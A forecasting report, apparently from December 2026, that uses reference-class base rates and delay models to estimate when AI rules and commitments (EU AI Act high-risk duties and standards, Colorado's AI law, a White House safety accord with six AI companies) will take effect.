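| China: labeling rules | 1 September 2025 | Took effect | On time | – |

Seven of the ten measures (70 percent) began on their original date, or five (50 percent) if those with a known pause in enforcement are excluded. Counting the Colorado AI Act as cancelled would reduce the number of postponements from two to one but would not change the seven.

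Ten cases are too few for a precise rate. Even a random sample of that size would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent around the 70 percent rate. The true uncertainty is larger because these cases are not a random sample. Colorado and California attract attention because their laws ran into trouble, and Minnesota's ban is well known partly because xAI sued. Four of the ten measures also come from California, and the same governor and largely the same legislators shaped three of those four.

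Adding three cases that began on time raises the on-time share from 70 to 77 percent. They are New York State's safeguards for AI companions, which began in November 2025, and Texas's general AI law and Illinois's law on AI in hiring, which both began in January 2026. Adding late cases would lower the share just as easily.

Nine of the ten dates were start dates for duties in a finished text, like those in the EU AI Act. The other was a deadline for a California agency to finish writing its rules on automated decisions, and the agency missed it by more than three years. For a rule that an agency still has to write, such as Colorado's, Atherley's 54 percent miss rate for federal direct mandates is a better starting point than the 30 percent of measures in this table that slipped.

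## How is a record of delays turned into a probability for one rule?

US agencies have met 46 percent of the deadlines Congress set for them to write specific rules. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new rule can therefore start with a 46 percent chance that it will be on time. Companies usually want a more specific answer, such as the chance that the rule will be out no later than six months after its deadline. Based on the past record, that chance is about 62 to 66 percent, before allowing for postponement or cancellation.

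This approach is called reference-class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the forecaster finds similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in that distribution, without trying to predict the particular events that will delay the project. For AI rules, the forecaster must also define the event exactly beforehand and allow for rules that are postponed or cancelled.

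### Fixing the event and the clock

Suppose a law requires the Department of Transportation to issue a final rule on AI driving systems in trucks by 30 June 2028. The event could be publication of the final rule in the Federal Register. The delay runs from 30 June, and the forecaster wants the probability that the rule will be published by 27 December, 180 days later.

A correct forecast can still mislead if the event is defined too loosely. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (The Act calls these general-purpose models.) The question resolved as "Yes" on 12 July 2024, with the users' combined forecast at 99 percent. But the duties on such models did not begin until August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, so a company could not have used this forecast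 to learn when it had to comply.

### Choosing the reference class

A class of very similar cases may be too small to give a stable rate. In Atherley's data, the Department of Commerce had only five deadlines in 2013–14 and met none. He left that period out of his table because a rate of 0 percent would have been misleading. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a class both art and science, and describes finding past projects with valid data as the hardest part of the method.

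Atherley's 1,892 direct mandates are a reasonable comparison group for the truck rule. A duty that starts on a date written into the law is better compared with other duties of that kind, such as those in state AI laws and the EU AI Act.

### How long a late rule takes

The base rate for direct mandates leaves a 54 percent chance that the agency misses the deadline. The simplest assumption about what happens next is that a late rule is equally likely to appear on any day, given that it hasn't appeared yet. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, which requires only one number, the mean delay of late rules in days, written *m*. The chance that the rule is still missing *t* days after its deadline is:

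0.54 × exp(−*t*/*m*)

Here exp(−*t*/*m*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*t*/*m*. For the truck rule, *t* is 180 days. If *m* is 386 days, the mean Wu quotes for all actions, then *t*/*m* is 0.466 and exp(−0.466) is 0.627. Multiplying by 0.54 gives a 0.34 chance that the rule is still missing, so the chance that it has arrived is 0.66. With the 508-day mean for significant actions, the chance that it has arrived is 0.62.

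| Days after the deadline | Chance the rule is out, *m* = 386 | *m* = 508 | *m* = 730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 180 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 365 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 730 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1,095 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The last column is there because the published means only roughly approximate *m*. In the formula, *m* is the mean delay for late rules alone, which could be about two years if the 386-day figure includes on-time rules.

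The exponential curve is a rough fit too. GAO found in its audit of the 1990 clean air law that the EPA had missed 301 deadlines and finished most of those actions an average of about 24 months late. An exponential curve with that mean implies that 61 percent of the 301 would be unfinished after one year and 37 percent after two. The actual shares were about 75 and 46 percent. The curve also gives extreme delays almost no probability. With a mean of 508 days, the chance that a rule is more than twenty years late is about one in three million, yet Wu cites reports of EPA rules that late. Sylvester gives another example of a long delay, a federal program to keep ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be made into explosives, away from terrorists. Congress required the program in 2008, and it was still incomplete when she wrote in 2024.

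Once an agency has missed the deadline, the forecaster drops the 0.54. The chance that an overdue rule appears within the next 180 days is 1 − exp(−180/*m*), or 37 percent if *m* is 386 and 30 percent if it is 508. The formula gives the same answer whether the rule is one day late or two years late, which is probably wrong. Suppose half of all late rules are easy and appear an average of 200 days after the deadline, while the other half are hard and take an average of 800. Just after the deadline, a late rule has a 40 percent chance of appearing within 180 days. After two years, nearly all the easy rules have been issued, and the chance for a rule still missing falls to 23 percent. A forecaster should use a larger *m* for a rule that is already long overdue.

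### Adjusting for known causes

The base rate already includes the effects of ordinary comment periods, White House reviews and staff shortages, because the past rules went through them too. A forecaster who lowered the base rate for each of these would count them twice. Adjustments make sense only for unusual circumstances, such as a very short deadline or an office with dozens of rules to write at once.

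The easiest way to make the adjustment is with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 46 percent chance of being on time is odds of 0.85. Atherley's figures suggest roughly how much overload lowers the odds. Agencies met fewer than 35 percent of the deadlines that fell in 2011, when two huge laws were coming into force, compared with 47.4 percent overall. The odds in 2011 were therefore at most about 0.6 times the usual odds. If the truck rule were one of dozens under a similar law, its odds would fall from 0.85 to about 0.51, or a 34 percent chance of being on time. With *m* at 508, the chance that the rule is out after 180 days would fall from 0.62 to 0.54.

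Other causes, such as a shutdown, usually call for adding days to the expected date and leaving the odds alone.

Adjustments can also reintroduce wishful thinking. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) makes comparing a project's risk with that of its class the last step in the method, and cautions that such judgments are subjective because nobody can test them at the planning stage. According to the report, an unbiased assessment of a project's own risks should either match the record of the class or include clear and reliable evidence for the difference. A draft rule already under White House review may be such evidence, but an agency's assurance that its rule is on track is not.

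### Allowing for cancellation and postponement

While a late rule is pending, the wait can end because the agency issues it or because someone cancels it. If *k* is the daily rate of cancellation, the chance that the rule is still pending becomes:

0.54 × exp(−(1/*m* + *k*) × *t*)

Of the rules that stop being pending, the share issued is (1/*m*) ÷ (1/*m* + *k*), and the rest are cancelled. No study in this field seems to have measured a yearly cancellation rate, so the next table uses 10 percent a year, or a *k* of about 0.00029 per day, only as an illustration.

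| Time after the deadline | *m* | Out, no cancellation | Out, 10% yearly cancellation | Cancelled | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 386 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 180 days | 508 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 730 days | 386 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 730 days | 508 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Cancellation hardly changes a six-month forecast, but it matters more over two years. If the yearly chance of cancellation were 30 percent and *m* were 508, the chance that the rule came out within two years would be 0.78 instead of 0.87.

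A steady yearly rate suits a duty in a statute, which only Congress can repeal. It suits an executive order less well, because most of the risk of revocation falls on the day a new president takes office. For a task under an order, the forecaster should first ask whether the agency will finish before that day, and then how likely the next president is to revoke the order.

Lawmakers can also move or cancel a deadline before it arrives, and the 46 percent applies mainly to deadlines that stayed in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Congress postpones the truck rule's deadline and a 5 percent chance that it cancels the duty. That leaves an 85 percent chance that the deadline arrives unchanged.

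| Final outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.85 × 0.46 | 39% |
| Late, but issued | 0.85 × 0.54 × 0.87 | 40% |
| Postponed | Assumed | 10% |
| Cancelled | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.54 × 0.13 | 11% |

The 0.87 is the share of late rules that the agency eventually issues, and the 0.13 is the share that are eventually cancelled, assuming *m* is 508 and the chance of cancellation is 10 percent a year. A forecaster who cares about when companies must comply needs a second forecast for the postponed cases, starting from the new date.

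### Updating after new deadlines

A few new results should adjust the base rate, not replace it. A standard way to do this is to treat the base rate as if it came from a small number of earlier deadlines. With a weight of ten deadlines, the 46 percent base rate counts as 4.6 met and 5.4 missed. Statisticians write this starting belief, or prior, as Beta(4.6, 5.4).

If agencies then miss all three comparable deadlines, the total becomes 4.6 met out of 13, and the estimate falls from 0.46 to 0.35. If they meet all three, it rises to 0.58.

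The prior counts 1,892 deadlines as only ten because individual agencies vary widely around the average, even though the large sample makes that average precise. Atherley gives rates for the four busiest agencies in up to five presidential terms each. These 19 rates range from 29 to 76 percent, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A prior worth ten deadlines allows for about that much variation, with a standard deviation of 15 points. After the same three misses, the probability would fall only to 0.43 with a prior worth fifty deadlines, but to 0.26 with one worth four.

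The calculation also assumes that the new deadlines are independent, which they rarely are if they come from one order. The three items that agencies missed in March 2026 came from the same president, fell due on the same day and involved similar legal risks. The Commerce Department was responsible for two of them. Whatever delayed one could easily have delayed the others. If the correlation between each pair of outcomes is 0.5, three deadlines carry as much information as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent ones. The estimate then falls to 4.6 ÷ 11.5, or 0.40. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the three misses would count as one, and the estimate would be 0.42.

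A forecaster must also count the deadlines that agencies met. The Justice Department met the same order's fourth fixed date. Three misses in four would give a probability of 0.40 even if all four were independent. All of these results deserve even less weight for a rule ordered by Congress, because they concern documents ordered by a president.

### Does this work better than planning from the inside?

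People who forecast their own work usually picture the steps ahead and add up the time. Psychologists call this the inside view, and they call the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 students predicted when they would submit their final-year theses. On average they expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average was longer. Only 30 percent of students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

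Buehler and colleagues also asked students to think aloud while they made predictions. About 71 percent of the thoughts concerned plans for the task, and only 1 percent concerned past problems. When students explained why they had been late before, they tended to blame temporary and specific causes, which made the past seem irrelevant. An agency that blames each delay on a shutdown or a hurricane can make the same mistake.

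A later experiment tested whether recalling past experience improves predictions. The 123 participants had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. In the control group, 29 percent finished by the time they had predicted. In a group that first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, 38 percent did, which was not a statistically significant difference. A third group also described how the exercise could end up taking as long as their past work usually did. In that group, 60 percent finished by the predicted time, and the predictions were, on average, almost free of optimism. But the typical error was no smaller, at 1.9 days compared with 1.8 in the control group, because the third group's predictions were too long about as often as they were too short.

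Given this result, a base rate can correct a tendency to expect rules too early without making it clearer which rules will be late. A company that must budget for many rules benefits from that correction even if forecasts for individual rules remain poor.

Studies of real projects are a closer guide to government agencies than studies of students. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan many times with random variations, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the progress made so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

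Matching projects more closely also seems to improve forecasts, up to a point. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, asked 76 project managers which features make projects similar, then tested the six best features on 52 real projects. Reference classes improved time forecasts by 4.3 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 2.6. The gain for time rose from 2.2 points when the projects in a class shared one feature to 6.9 when they shared five, then fell to 6.6 when they shared six. With only 52 projects, that drop could easily be chance.

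When Servranckx and colleagues also used the spread of past errors to set the correction, the time forecasts became 6.4 points worse than the original plans. They suspect that this overcorrected for optimism. A forecaster who wants a single expected date should therefore not add a safety margin to the average delay. But estimating a probability requires the spread. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the planners' best guess toward the class average and widens their range to match that of past outcomes.

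Political forecasting provides some indirect support. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course on avoiding common biases during a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The study didn't test the use of base rates alone, and none of these studies tested forecasts of regulatory deadlines.

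### Are old base rates any use for AI?

Atherley's data end in 2014, and agencies may have become faster or slower since. The lowest and highest yearly on-time rates in his data can be used to estimate how much this matters. With *m* at 386, the chance that a rule was out within 180 days of its deadline would be 0.59 if the true on-time rate were 35 percent, as in 2011, and 0.81 if it were 70 percent, as in 2000. The range is wide, but even at the low end a rule would be more likely than not to arrive within six months, unless delays have also become much longer.

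A better remedy is to collect new data. The British government's guidance on optimism in transport planning dates from 2004, and *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* revisits the evidence behind it. Researchers could do the same for US rules. A random sample of 100 deadlines since 2015 would measure the on-time rate to within about ten percentage points, if it included rules the agencies never issued.

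The objection that AI is unlike older subjects is stronger. Past cases are a poor guide if the causes of delay have changed, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the method may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. But an AI rule goes through the same drafting, comments and White House review as other rules. If a lack of technical expertise halved the odds that AI rules were on time, the chance of being on time would fall to 30 percent. With *m* at 508, the chance that a rule was out by 180 days after its deadline would fall from 0.62 to 0.51. AI policy has differed more clearly in how readily a new president reverses it, so a forecaster should raise the chance of cancellation before changing the chance of lateness.

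A forecaster can also choose a reference class that produces the answer they want. Servranckx and colleagues warn that letting a project's manager choose the class can bring back the inside view. All four classes below could plausibly apply to the truck rule.

| Reference class, from Atherley | On time | Out after 180 days, *m* = 386 |
|---|---|---|
| All deadlines | 47% | 67% |
| Direct mandates | 46% | 66% |
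| Department of Transportation, all years | About 40% | 62% |
| Department of Transportation, 2009–2012 | 29% | 55% |

An opponent of the rule could cite the last row and a supporter the first, but their forecasts would differ by only 12 points. Forecasters can best guard against picking a class to suit their views by choosing it before looking at its rate and publishing the results for the main alternatives.

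Deadlines also differ in difficulty, and some are impossible to meet. Mastrodimos describes a law that gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. The Department of Energy applied in 2008, but Congress repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left and estimated that it needed $14 million a month. The commission missed its deadline, and a 46 percent forecast would have been unreasonable once so little money was left.

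The base rate includes many deadlines that are hard to meet, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important actions, as Gersen and O'Connell found. The forecaster still has to check whether the new deadline is much harder than usual. If a costly rule is due within a year and work has barely begun, the chance of being on time is close to zero. The chance that the rule is out by 180 days after the deadline is then about 30 percent with *m* at 508, less than half what the ordinary base rate implies.

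## When are the AI rules now promised likely to take effect?

The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI have about a 65 percent chance of starting on 2 December 2027, but there is only about a 15 percent chance that a complete set of standards will be ready by then. The six companies in the White House's AI accord will probably say that they hired outside auditors by the end of December 2026, though outsiders may struggle to check this. Colorado's new AI law will almost certainly take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't punish violations until mid-February at the earliest.

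These and the other probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made in early December 2026. Each starts from the record of similar deadlines and is then adjusted by judgment. The ranges show how far another forecaster's estimate could reasonably differ.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on monitoring the safety of their AI models. It had four points and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

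The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by that date too, so a company whose committee meets in February could still say it kept its commitment.

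Atherley's 54 percent miss rate is the wrong starting point for these promises because a company, unlike an agency writing a rule, can form a team or sign a contract without anyone's permission. Four weeks may therefore be enough. But nobody can easily force a company to keep a voluntary promise, and the company largely decides what counts as keeping it. The bigger risk is that companies will meet the dates by doing very little, which a count of days late would not show.

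The closest precedent is a pledge that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most powerful models. The policies were due by 10 February 2025. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, checked only whether each company had published a policy. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the pledge, bringing the total to 20, and METR (2025) counted policies from 12 of them. METR's December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same 12. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no framework, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs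 on devices.

Most companies that had published nothing within a few weeks of the Seoul deadline had still published nothing by the end of the year. Late US rules usually appear eventually, so the formula for them would overestimate the chance that a company will keep a voluntary promise after missing its deadline.

All six companies that signed the accord are among METR's 12. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that six out of six isn't treated as certainty, gives a starting rate of seven out of eight, or 88 percent, per company. Raising that to about 95 percent is justified for five of them, because hiring an auditor is easier than writing a safety policy and the companies agreed to the date only four weeks ahead.

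The figure for SpaceX should be lower, perhaps 80 percent. METR counted xAI in March 2025, when xAI had released only a draft. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version. The framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline.

If five of the companies each have a 95 percent chance of hiring an auditor on time, the sixth has an 80 percent chance, and they act independently, the chance that all six do so is 62 percent. If the same pressures affect them all, it could be as high as 80 percent. A range of 60 to 80 percent covers both cases, provided that a statement from the company or the White House is enough to show that an auditor was hired on time.

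The same reasoning gives 85 to 95 percent for the internal teams, because these companies already employ safety staff. It gives 55 to 75 percent for the roadmaps, because the companies must announce them and can't complete them in private. A range of 70 to 85 percent seems right for the minimum standards due in January, because all 12 policies in METR's collection already include some plan for internal or external oversight that companies can build on.

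The chance that everything happens on time is lower. Six companies each made five commitments, for a total of 30. Even if each commitment had a 95 percent chance of being met on time, the chance of meeting all 30 would be only 21 percent if they were independent. They are closely linked, so 35 to 50 percent is more realistic.

### What a kept promise would prove

Outsiders will find it harder to confirm that the companies have done these things. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight earlier commitments, from 2023, using public evidence and 30 yes-or-no indicators. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was only 17 percent.

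A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found too little public evidence, so some low scores may reflect secrecy. The 2023 promises had no completion dates, so the 53 percent figure does not measure how often companies meet deadlines. It is a better guide to how often outsiders can verify such promises. It happens to be close to the 52 percent of Biden's 90-day tasks that Stanford researchers could confirm.

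If each of the six companies had a 50 percent chance of publicly naming its auditor by 31 December, the chance that all six would do so is less than 2 percent if they decide independently and 50 percent if they decide together. A reasonable estimate for all six is 10 to 20 percent. The companies promised to hire an auditor, which they can do without naming the firm.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or set rules for conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit to minor risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. The gap makes the December date easier to meet and less informative.

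The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A forecaster who wants to know when an outsider will have tested a model's safeguards needs a separate question, such as whether any of the six companies will publish an auditor's findings by the end of 2027.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began its own 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

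Short reports need a different reference class from company promises and binding rules. Officials can write these reports without public comment, but several agencies may have to agree on the text. The 52 percent hit rate under Biden's order is a reasonable starting estimate. Counting that rate as ten earlier deadlines and adding the one hit and three misses under Trump's December 2025 order lowers the estimate to 44 percent. A range of 30 to 50 percent allows for the links between those misses and for the chance that the task force finishes without publishing anything.

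Its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Even if an agency proposed a binding rule on 12 February, the usual 500 to 600 days would put the final version between late June and early October 2028. This process probably has less than a 10 percent chance of producing a rule that is in force by the end of 2028.

### Will the EU's high-risk dates hold?

The best comparison for the EU's high-risk duties is other EU laws that had already been postponed once. For those laws, the new date holds roughly 50 to 67 percent of the time.

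The estimate can be slightly higher for the rules on stand-alone systems, due on 2 December 2027, because Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date and because the radio equipment law, the nearest precedent, took effect on its second date. But most of the AI standards are still missing, and many businesses dislike the duties themselves. The resulting estimate is 55 to 75 percent.

A Commission proposal to change the date would be by far the most important news. The Digital Omnibus took 250 days to go from proposal to law. At that speed, a new proposal would have to appear by 27 March 2027 to take effect before the duties start. But lawmakers can move much faster when a bill does little except change a date. In late 2024 they postponed the deforestation law less than three months after the Commission proposed the delay.

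The lack of a proposal in March would therefore be only mildly reassuring. If the Commission still has not proposed a delay by early September 2027, the chance that the date holds should rise to about 90 percent. If it proposes one before then, the chance should fall to about 20 percent, because Parliament and the Council have shown that they will accept a delay.

The duties for AI in regulated products, due on 2 August 2028, have a slightly lower chance of starting on time, 50 to 70 percent. There is more time for something to change, and disagreement over these products already held up the last negotiations. A second delay for stand-alone systems would probably move the product date too, so multiplying the two chances as if they were independent would understate the chance that both dates hold. If the stand-alone date has a 65 percent chance of holding and the product date has a 60 percent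 chance, multiplying gives 39 percent, but the chance that both hold is probably around 50 percent.

### Will the standards and sandboxes be ready?

At the beginning of December 2026, the standards for the nine unfinished subjects were about 19 months late. Under the formula for overdue US rules, each has a 39 percent chance of arriving in the 362 days before the high-risk duties begin if the average delay is 730 days, and a 51 percent chance if it is 508 days.

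Those figures are probably too low, because the drafts are moving forward. The standard on risk management reached public consultation in May 2026. If it takes a year to get from consultation to publication in the Official Journal, as the first standard did, companies will be able to rely on it by about May 2027. It has a 65 to 85 percent chance of being ready by 2 December that year, which allows six months for delays.

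A complete set is much less likely. If each of the nine remaining subjects has a 60 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all nine are ready would be 1 percent if their outcomes were independent and 60 percent if they were perfectly correlated. The same two organizations run the work and the same Commission staff review it, but each subject has its own technical disputes. That suggests a 10 to 20 percent chance for the full set.

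The next table combines the two questions, assuming a 65 percent chance that the date holds and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that all the standards are ready.

| Position on 2 December 2027 | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Duties start with a complete set of standards | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13% |
| Duties start with some standards missing | 0.65 × 0.80 | 52% |
| Lawmakers have moved the date | 1 − 0.65 | 35% |

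Most likely, the duties will start and some companies will have to demonstrate compliance without all the standards they wanted. The 65 percent figure alone does not show this.

The standards bodies have less than a 3 percent chance of finishing before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing new from an extension. A list of the drafts that have reached public consultation would be far more useful. At the pace of the first standard, any draft that enters consultation after early December 2026 will not be finished by the time the duties start.

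The legal deadline of 2 August 2027 for the national sandboxes has an 85 to 95 percent chance of staying unchanged. Lawmakers have only 240 days left to change it and little reason to do so, because no company breaks the law if a country's sandbox is late.

EU countries met only 18 percent of their deadlines for five major EU directives. They have had an extra year this time, and the AI Act lets them share a sandbox, which should help. Even so, only about 30 to 55 percent of the 27 countries, or 8 to 15, are likely to be ready. The chance that all 27 will be ready is below 5 percent. Even if each country had a 90 percent chance and acted independently, all of them would succeed only 6 percent of the time.

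### Colorado's pending rules

The duties in Colorado's new AI law are due to begin on 1 January 2027, and there is at least a 97 percent chance that they will. The legislature won't open its regular session before then, so only a special session or a new court order could realistically stop them from starting on time.

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The estimate starts from the 46 percent on-time rate for direct mandates, but this rule is far more advanced than most because it has already had a revised draft and a hearing. Attorney General Weiser also leaves office in January, which gives his staff a reason to finish. If these facts double or triple the odds, the chance of meeting the deadline rises to between 63 and 72 percent. But the revised draft was late and business groups still want changes, so a range of 60 to 75 percent is fair. Formal adoption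 in December would meet the deadline, while another draft for comment would make a miss nearly certain.

It's much harder to say when the state will be able to punish companies, because that depends on xAI's lawsuit. If Weiser adopts the rules at the end of December and the judge takes three or four months to rule on an injunction, enforcement could begin in May or June. Late rules, a slower judge or a win for xAI would delay it. The chance that Colorado can punish new violations by 1 July 2027 is perhaps 35 to 50 percent, but this is the weakest estimate here because there's no good set of similar cases.

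### The estimates together

| Event | Starting point | Estimate | News that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six accord companies say they have an auditor by 31 December 2026 | 88% per company, from the Seoul pledge | 60–80% | Silence from SpaceX in late December |
| All six publicly name the auditor by then | About half of similar promises verifiable | 10–20% | The first companies to name theirs |
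| All six say they have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | 88% per company | 70–85% | A missed December date |
| Task force publishes its conclusions by 12 February 2027 | 52% of Biden's 90-day tasks | 30–50% | The science advisers' report |
| EU stand-alone high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | 50–67% of once-postponed laws | 55–75% | A Commission proposal to delay |
| EU high-risk duties for products start on 2 August 2028 | 50–67% | 50–70% | A delay for stand-alone systems |
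| All ten subjects have EU standards by 2 December 2027 | 39–51% for each one missing | 10–20% | Drafts reaching consultation |
| EU sandbox deadline stays at 2 August 2027 | 50–67% | 85–95% | A fast-track bill in spring 2027 |
| All 27 countries have access to a sandbox by then | 18% of national deadlines | Under 5% | Countries agreeing to share |
| Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027 | 70% of state and foreign AI measures | At least 97% | A special session |
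| Colorado adopts its rules by 1 January 2027 | 46% of direct mandates | 60–75% | Adoption, or another draft |
| Colorado can punish new violations by 1 July 2027 | No good class | 35–50% | The judge's timetable |

### Comparing an estimate with a market price

These estimates use only past cases, with no adjustment toward prediction market prices or forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. A live price can be a useful check if the question concerns exactly the same event, but often it doesn't. A question that resolved on a White House announcement about the auditors could reasonably trade at 70 percent while one that required six named firms traded at 15 percent, because the two questions concern different events.

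The wording of a forecasting question matters just as much for the EU dates. "Will the high-risk rules apply in December 2027?" might resolve as "Yes" if any of the rules applied then, even if lawmakers had exempted half of the systems. The Metaculus question on foundation models had a similar problem.

A market price can also differ from the true probability because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in December 2027, traders can earn 4 percent interest elsewhere and the market pays no interest on their stakes. They will then pay only about 91 cents for a contract they think is 95 percent likely to pay out. In a market with few traders, one person with a strong opinion can move the price much further than that.

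If the wording of the market's question matches the forecaster's and many people are trading, a large gap between the market price and the forecast deserves attention. The traders may know of a draft proposal or a delayed vote that a base rate can't include. A forecaster who finds no such explanation could reasonably move about halfway toward the market. For example, an estimate of 65 percent and a market at 81 percent would give 73 percent.

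### Planning for 60 percent and for 95 percent

A company should treat a date with a 95 percent chance of holding as fixed. It can hire staff, sign contracts and tell customers when it will comply. Colorado's start date is one of these dates, although enforcement will begin later.

With a 60 percent date, the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *W* be the money a company wastes if it prepares on schedule and the date then moves, and *L* the loss if it waits and the date holds. Preparing on schedule is cheaper on average if the chance that the date holds is greater than:

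*W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

Suppose a maker of hiring software would waste €300,000 by preparing for a date that moved. If being unprepared would cost it €900,000 in lost sales and penalties, it should prepare for any date with more than a 25 percent chance of holding, which includes both 60 and 95 percent. If being unprepared would cost only €100,000, the threshold rises to 75 percent, so the company should prepare at 95 percent but hold back at 60 percent.

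Most companies can also start part of the work now. An inventory of AI systems and good technical records will be useful whenever the EU duties begin. Building software to follow a draft standard is riskier, because the final version may differ. Contracts can refer to the day the duties apply rather than a fixed date, so nobody has to renegotiate if lawmakers change it.

A company that depends on several dates should also estimate the chance that at least one will move. If it has ten independent dates, each with a 95 percent chance of holding, that chance is about 40 percent.

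Regulators, unlike companies, can change the odds that a rule takes effect on time. When a date has a 95 percent chance of holding, they should focus on hiring and training the people who will enforce the rule. When the chance is 60 percent, the Commission could announce by the end of March 2027 whether it will seek another delay. That would leave enough time for ordinary lawmaking and spare companies from guessing until the last week. The Commission could also list the evidence it will accept where standards are missing, since missing standards are the most likely situation in December 2027.

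Forecasters who give each of ten dates a 60 percent chance of being met should expect four to be missed, so one miss is weak evidence about whether the forecast was good. Raising the number to 95 percent to sound confident worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 60 percent, a forecast of 60 percent has an average Brier score of 0.24 and a forecast of 95 percent averages 0.36, where lower is better. At 95 percent, two misses in the first five dates would be a strong sign that the forecaster was overconfident or overlooked a cause that the dates shared.
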